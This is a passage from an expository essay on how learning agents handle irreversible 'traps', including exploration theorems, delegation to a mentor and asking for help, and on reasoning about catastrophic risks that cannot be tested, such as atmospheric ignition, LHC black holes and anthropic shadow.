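and it has to make that choice m times to complete the expedition. For ten steps, the cap is 1 in 1,100, so the chance of completing the expedition this way is less than one in 10³⁰. Other expeditions may happen to recommend the same actions, which would raise the chance. Still, a guarantee about the infinite future says little about what the agent will know after a million periods.

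The guarantees also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. A horizon that grows with age can help a Bayesian agent in environments without traps, but here it makes learning harder. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the agent weights the reward in period t by 1/(t(t + 1)), no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in every computable environment. To rule out a late change, the agent must sometimes explore for its whole horizon, which under this weighting grows in proportion to its age.

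### Why such agents try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work out what this much exploration does to an agent in a dangerous environment. They assume the true environment has no "heaven", meaning the agent's value never approaches 1, the value of getting the maximum reward forever.

Suppose a strongly optimal agent keeps coming to the edge of a roof. It has jumped nine times and survived, and it never jumps again. Some program describes a world that is the same until the tenth jump, after which every reward is the highest possible. The agent never makes that jump, so its experience is identical in both worlds. But in the second world it could reach a value of 1 every time it stands on the edge, and its actual value stays well below that. Because the gap never closes, the agent isn't strongly optimal,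 which contradicts the assumption. A strongly optimal agent must then jump a tenth time, and by the same argument an eleventh.

In any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent must carry out every finite course of action that a program can describe, and must do so infinitely often. If each attempt has at least some fixed, nonzero probability of causing an event, the chance that the event never happens shrinks to zero as the attempts continue. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on each jump has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 jumps and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

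Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. They call an agent *incapacitated* if it can no longer destroy itself, because in the real world such an agent has usually lost most of its powers. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means. The result is slightly weaker for a weakly optimal agent, which may still get opportunities for self-destruction, but only in a share of periods that shrinks to zero.

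A strongly optimal agent would have to jump from a great height to find out whether it could fly. One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly this way. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

The theorem puts no limit on how long an agent could live before its exploration killed it. It also applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment, including those where the tenth jump leads to heaven. A designer who excludes such environments can build an agent that learns a great deal without ever jumping, but the designer has to know which environments to exclude, and has to learn this from something other than the agent's own trials.

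### A trial with no way back

Hutter's example of two doors, one of which leads to zero reward forever, showed that an agent can't reliably avoid a trap it knows nothing about. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the same point with two environments. In the first, action a is safe and taking action b even once is ruinous, and in the second, the roles are reversed.

Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. An agent that starts with b with probability q loses everything with probability q in the first environment and 1 − q in the second. One of these is at least 1/2, so no learner can do well in both. Researchers usually avoid this by assuming there are no traps, or by returning the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. Others judge each action only by what was still possible when the agent took it, but Kosoy notes that the algorithms that do well on this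 measure eventually enter every trap they encounter.

A Bayesian agent can still choose sensibly by weighing the probabilities. Take the earlier choice between a safe 1/2 per period and an untried action that pays 1 with probability p, but suppose that a failed trial now leaves the agent with 0 forever. With discount factor d, the trial is worthwhile when

$$\frac{p}{1-d}>\frac{1}{2(1-d)},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac12$$

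The discount factor cancels out, because success and failure both last forever.

Many real trials lie between these extremes. Suppose a failure is permanent with probability q, and otherwise the agent can go back to the safe action in the next period. The threshold becomes

$$p>\frac{1-s}{2-s},\qquad s=d(1-q)$$

This is the threshold for a reversible trial with d replaced by d(1 − q), so the risk of a permanent failure has the same effect as making the agent less patient.

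| Discount factor d | Threshold if failure is reversible | If failure is permanent one time in ten | If failure is always permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

An extremely patient agent would try a reversible action with almost any chance of success. But if one failure in ten is permanent, an agent needs at least a 1/11 (about 0.09) chance of success to try the action, however patient it is.

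### Learning from an adviser

Kosoy's solution, *delegative reinforcement learning*, lets the agent ask an adviser to act in its place and then see what the adviser did and what followed. The adviser must never enter a trap, and in every state must have at least some small probability of taking the best action. It can otherwise perform poorly. If no action is a trap, for instance, an adviser who chooses completely at random is good enough.

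The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser, and drops any whose probability falls too low. It draws a hypothesis from the list, as in Thompson sampling, and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take that action in this state under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because the adviser takes only safe actions. If not, the agent delegates to the adviser.

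Kosoy proves that the agent's average loss per period is at most proportional to (1 − d)^(1/4). The number of delegations grows roughly in proportion to (1 − d)^(−1/4). Making 1 − d ten thousand times smaller therefore reduces the bound on average loss tenfold, but the agent delegates about ten times as often over its whole life. Having a hundred times as many hypotheses raises the bound more than a thousandfold, so the theorem guarantees little for an agent that starts with very many.

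Cohen and colleagues' 2020 agent, Mentee, considers every computable environment. It explores only by letting a mentor act, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more from the mentor. The probability that it defers shrinks to zero, and in the long run its policy does at least as well as the mentor's would. This comparison, too, starts from Mentee's current position, so it can hold even after Mentee, acting on its own, has made a wrong prediction and fallen into a trap where the mentor could do no better.

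Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. One kind of cell paid a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. A cell could also hold a trap, and an agent that entered it received −30 in every period from then on. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of periods. In their earlier experiments without traps, Inq had matched BayesExp and, on a larger grid, beaten Thompson sampling, so these methods explored well when mistakes could be undone. Mentee's success, however, depended on a mentor who knew where every trap was.

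Both approaches become harder to apply when an agent never meets exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If x and x′ are two situations, m(x) is the mentor's action in x, and μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action y in x, then for some constant L

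$$|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Suppose L is 0.1 and the agent copies what the mentor did in a situation 0.01 away. This adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe. But an agent that took the full 0.001 risk 1,000 times would have about a 37% chance of surviving, even if the mentor's own actions were perfectly safe. The agent therefore has to ask the mentor often enough to keep the total added risk small.

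Plaut and colleagues prove that similarity alone is not enough. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the agent knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless, it can make both the total added risk and the rate of asking shrink to zero over time.

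In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that falls into a trap gets no credit for doing as well as possible from inside it. The average loss still shrinks to zero, but slowly if it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With n numbers, the upper bound on the average loss after T periods falls roughly as T to the power of −1/(2n + 2). Halving that bound takes 16 times as many periods when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10.

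In all these designs, the adviser must already know enough to avoid traps. A surgeon can give a trainee this knowledge because earlier surgeons learned it from mistakes that harmed patients. But if no adviser has ever tried an action, the agent has nobody to copy. Kosoy's agent will never take an action that it believes the adviser would always avoid, even if that action is the best one available.

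### Should an agent explore more than its prior recommends?

Cohen and colleagues put numbers on the case in which AIXI settles for a familiar 1/2 and gives up on an action that has paid 0 so far but might start paying 1. Their simplified agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the action never paying, and spreads the rest over all possible starting periods, with earlier ones more likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the action at once gives an expected value of about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But suppose the agent tries it in period 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will ever pay is then 1/103, and another trial is worth at most

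$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.46$$

so the agent never tries it again, even if the action later starts paying.

Anyone who thinks a good agent must learn whatever its prior will see this as a failure. Leike argues that asymptotic optimality is the only standard for general environments that is independent of the prior, achievable by some agent, and not met by every agent. Being optimal under one's own prior is much less impressive, since a dogmatic prior can make almost any behaviour optimal.

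Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for the agent to stop exploring. Leike acknowledges that asymptotic optimality does not depend on what an agent does in any finite time and gives it no reason to avoid traps. He credits Toby Ord with the concise statement that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

The case for extra exploration is much stronger when an agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike proves that if an agent can recover, its horizon grows neither too fast nor too unevenly, and its expected gap shrinks to zero, then its regret grows more slowly than time. The average loss from exploring therefore disappears in the long run, while an agent with a bad prior may keep losing the same amount in every period. When failure may be permanent, no later reward can make up for exploration that causes it, and the agent has to rely on its probabilities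 even though they may be wrong.

The agent may not know which kind of environment it is in, and it can't safely test whether a mistake is permanent by making it. Someone else may be able to limit the damage in advance. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the way parents try to let children explore where they might break an arm but not where they might break their neck.

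## What can stand in for a test that cannot be run?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The only direct test was to explode one, and if the atmosphere ignited, nobody would survive to use the result. Nobody had exploded one before, either, so physicists had to settle the question by argument. They have since had to use argument to assess risks from particle accelerators and theories about things too small for any instrument to detect.

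### Calculating whether the air could burn

If a nuclear explosion heats the surrounding air enough, nitrogen nuclei fuse when they collide, and the energy they release might heat the next layer of air until its nuclei fuse too. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the first bomb would not create the necessary temperature or pressure. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so when the test went ahead in July 1945, the physicists could not rule out that the air would ignite.

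The following year, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report. Hot air also loses energy, because its electrons emit X-rays that escape through the transparent air around them. A reaction can keep spreading only if fusion releases energy faster than the X-rays carry it away. The three therefore calculated

$$\text{safety factor}=\frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy production}}$$

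"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) calculates the ratio of the rate at which heated air would lose energy to the rate at which nuclear reactions in it would produce energy. If this ratio is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Where measurements were lacking, the paper uses assumptions that exaggerate the danger, such as that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch and that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most thought possible.

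Even so, the factor stayed above 1, but it fell as the air got hotter, which a passage that Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* calls "disquieting". Just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees, the factor was only about 1.6. A margin that narrow would not be reassuring by itself, since the designers of Castle Bravo underestimated its yield by a larger factor. However, the 1.6 includes the exaggerated assumptions, and a real explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller added that a bomb able to heat enough air to the dangerous temperature would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres. In a hot region that large, escaping light would take extra energy from the electrons and stop the reaction.

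They also admitted that they could not exclude some less simple way for the atmosphere to burn. Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres, they wrote, might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. They called for further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator that could measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher writes that the measurements confirmed Teller's estimate, but Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than Teller had assumed. The conclusion holds either way, because it needed only an upper limit on fusion.

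A calculation can therefore replace one unacceptable experiment with harmless experiments on its parts. It needs a safe limit for every uncertain quantity and a complete list of the ways disaster could happen. Measurements can supply the limits but can't show that the list is complete. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory instead asked what a spreading explosion would require. They found that the oceans could ignite if they held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and somebody set off a 20-million-megaton bomb. The largest bomb ever tested was about 50 megatons.

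### When nature has already run the experiment

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, was built to smash protons together at energies of up to 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV). Before it started, some people feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. For this to happen, gravity would have to be far stronger at very short distances than physicists have observed, which is possible if space has extra dimensions. Stephen Hawking's widely accepted prediction that small black holes evaporate almost instantly would also have to be wrong.

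Physicists had a general answer to such fears. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have hit the Earth throughout its history, and some of these collisions exceed 100 TeV. If collisions like these destroyed planets, the Earth would not be here.

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision creates travels at nearly the speed of light and may pass through the planet. At the LHC, two beams meet head-on, and some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. The Earth's survival might therefore show only that fast black holes are harmless.

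The gap is small for black holes with an electric charge, because electrical forces slow them down. The Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop those well above 100 TeV. But a neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity. It would hit about one particle on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun could not stop it. Giddings and Mangano considered the possibility that black holes lose their charge but don't evaporate, although they know of no consistent theory in which this happens.

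Their solution was to look at white dwarfs, the remains of burnt-out stars, which can have more mass than the Sun in a ball about the size of the Earth. A white dwarf is dense enough to stop a neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray. The argument then depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its unusually strong short-range form to the familiar one:

- If that distance is below about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first.
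- If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old.

Every possible distance meets at least one of these conditions. Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. They also allowed for the strong magnetic fields that keep some cosmic rays away from a white dwarf, and for the possibility that the rays are mostly heavy nuclei, which would produce fewer black holes. They used neutron stars, which are denser than white dwarfs, as a further check.

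Natural events can stand in for a test only if they match the proposed action in every way that affects the danger. The original argument matched the energy of the collisions but not the speed of what they produced. The events must also have involved something that would show visible damage if the danger were real. White dwarfs meet this condition better than the Earth does, because astronomers would still be here to notice if white dwarfs were missing.

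### The chance that the argument is wrong

Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Such a small number is hard to trust because physicists make mistakes far more often than that.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the difficulty as a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. The probability that people need is

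$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose the reported risk of a disaster is one in a billion, but the argument behind that figure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the probability of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the total risk. This is a thousand times the reported figure, so lowering that figure to 10⁻⁴⁰ would hardly change the total.

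The correction matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. If a report gives a 10% chance of disaster, adding one in a million makes no practical difference.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. In one safety argument for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, the estimate that the annual risk of one kind of disaster was below two in a billion depended on about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%.

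Such mistakes can be in the theory, in the model that applies it or in the arithmetic. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory left out radioactivity, which nobody had discovered, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Many mistakes in a safety report would not make its conclusion false. In the example, if that chance were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the possibility of error would add almost nothing to the estimated risk. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what value to use for the LHC. They calculate that with an acceptable limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a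 flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume this without further argument.

Critics might reply that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so is perfectly safe. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. But people had described a way the LHC could destroy the world, although an improbable one.

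A second argument can reduce the chance of error if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if there is also a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake that ruins both, the chance that both fail rises to about one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for using several layers of argument. The argument from white dwarfs, for example, doesn't depend on Hawking's theory, so an error in that theory would not affect it.

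### Is survival evidence of safety?

Five years after RHIC began running, physicist Max Tegmark and philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. Life on Earth has survived for nearly four billion years, but this does not by itself show that planet-destroying events are rare, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that even if such events sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still look back on an unbroken record of survival.

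Earth's survival is weak evidence that a disaster is unlikely, because nobody would be here to observe Earth's destruction. The survival of other objects avoids this problem if their destruction would have left observers alive. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. This works for most disasters, but not for vacuum decay, in which space would change to a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy anything else before it reached them.

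For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were common, few regions would last long enough to form planets that late, and most observers would live on older ones. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets would form at time t without decay, and let τ be the average time before decay reaches a given region. The formation dates that observers find should then follow

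$$f^{*}(t)\propto f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

If τ, the average time before a natural disaster destroys a planet, is one billion years, a planet that forms four billion years later is e⁴, or about 55, times less likely to exist. Earth's late formation therefore counts against small values of τ, and Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9% confidence that τ is above 1.1 billion years. The Brookhaven safety report suggested that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators. Together, these figures give an annual risk from accelerators of at most 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion.

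In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent objects that a planet's formation date usually carries no such information. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so planets formed early and late are equally likely to survive their first few billion years. The factor e^(−t/τ) is justified only for a disaster that would also have prevented the planet from forming, such as vacuum decay. In the revised version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay.

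Kent's other objections are harder to answer. Under the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report, natural disasters are only ten times as frequent as accelerator disasters, which raises the limit to 10⁻¹⁰. Kent also argues that even 10⁻¹² is not reassuringly small when the disaster would kill everyone and prevent all future generations from existing.

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom extended the worry to disasters that only sometimes kill everyone, such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. They argued that people systematically underestimate how often these happen, because the worst cases leave nobody to count them. In one of their examples, an eruption has a 1/2 chance of happening in each period, and life has a 1/10 chance of surviving it. Among histories with survivors, eruptions happen in only

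$$\frac{0.5\times 0.1}{0.5+0.5\times 0.1}=\frac{1}{11}$$

of periods, so the true rate is 5.5 times what survivors typically see.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should therefore raise their estimate. Suppose they find one eruption in eleven periods and compare two hypotheses, that the true chance is 1/2 or that it is 1/11. Given that life survived, one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 1/2. But survival is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. Taken together, the survival and the single eruption favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1. The ratio would be the same for a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses, because the chance of surviving one eruption is the same under both hypotheses and cancels out.

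The dispute is about whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence. Thomas imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety and learns something from seeing life there survive. Someone on Earth can know all the same facts, and Thomas sees no reason why also knowing "I am the one on Earth" should cancel their value as evidence. It doesn't matter that the survivor could not have observed anything else, because what someone should believe depends on the evidence they have. This seems right for the simple model, although Thomas acknowledges that some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world give a different answer.

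For disasters that always kill everyone, the choice between these views may matter less than it seems. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, applying the rule of three to four billion years gives a 95% upper limit of one such disaster per 1.3 billion years. Without relying on survival, Tegmark and Bostrom get a 95% upper limit for vacuum decay of one per 2.5 billion years.

Either kind of evidence works only if the danger was present throughout the record. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war and engineered microbes from their limit for this reason. Billions of years without such technologies would look the same whether or not the technologies were deadly.

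### A theory without known rivals

Sometimes a test would be safe but is beyond our technology. According to string theory, the smallest constituents of matter are vibrating strings, and the theory might explain gravity and all the other forces together. But the strings are probably too small to be revealed by any accelerator we know how to build.

The philosopher Richard Dawid argues that physicists nevertheless have some evidence for string theory. They have searched for decades without finding a satisfactory alternative. String theory also grew out of a research programme that has succeeded before. Particle physicists adopted the Higgs mechanism, for example, partly because they had no satisfactory alternative, and in 2012 physicists at the LHC found the predicted particle.

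Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, give a Bayesian proof that failing to find a rival can support a theory. The proof adds a variable for the number of adequate rivals that exist, including any that nobody has thought of. If there are few, scientists are more likely to find none, and the theory they have is more likely to be right. Failing to find a rival is therefore evidence that few exist, which raises the probability of the theory. The proof assumes that scientists are unsure of the number of rivals at the start, and that the search affects the theory's probability only through what it reveals about that number.

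For example, suppose a theory has either no rivals, with probability 20%, or three equally good ones, with probability 80%. One of the candidates must be right. The theory then starts with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. How much it gains from an unsuccessful search depends on how likely the search was to miss all three rivals:

| Chance of finding no rival if three exist | Probability of the theory after the search |
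|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 41% |
| 1 | 40% |

Scientists may find no rival to a theory because the problem is too hard, and the proof includes a separate quantity for that difficulty. In the bottom rows of the table, this explanation leaves the theory with almost no support. The programme's record can help, because if undiscovered, better rivals had usually existed for earlier theories that seemed to have none, many of those earlier theories should have failed their tests.

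Tushar Menon objects in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019) that failing to find rivals makes a theory significantly more probable only if scientists start with implausible probabilities for the number of rivals. Suppose there is a 1% chance of no rivals and a 99% chance of 99 rivals. If a search that would miss all 99 half the time finds none, the theory's probability rises only from about 2% to 3%. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that a successful field can plausibly assume the probabilities the argument needs. The argument therefore depends on the field's track record to justify expecting few rivals before the search.

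Philippe van Basshuysen, in a reply subtitled *An Empiricist Note*, argues that the proof cannot persuade anyone who does not already accept that a theory can gain support without observation. The proof applies only to people who are unsure how many rival theories would fit the same data. Someone who is certain that there are countless rivals, for instance, has no reason to become more confident in a theory when a search for alternatives fails.

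The history of science partly supports the sceptic. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors came to prefer. Newton's theory of gravitation, for example, had no serious rival for two centuries, until Einstein proposed a better theory. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record of science*, defends this problem of "unconceived alternatives" as a deep one. Dellsén, in *Realism and the absence of rivals*, replies that the danger depends on social and historical conditions, such as how scientific communities are organised. A large community that rewards people for proposing rivals is more likely to find them than a small one that discourages dissent.

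Physicists also disagree about whether string theory already has rivals. Loop quantum gravity also tries to combine gravity with quantum theory, but it does not try to unify all the forces. It counts as a rival only if the goal is to explain gravity, so people have to agree on what string theory is for before they can count its rivals and use the argument.

Even when the argument works, it may provide enough support for some decisions and not others. A rise in confidence in a theory from 40% to 50% could reasonably persuade a physicist to work on it for years, but would be far too little for a safety case that relied on the theory to rule out the destruction of the Earth.
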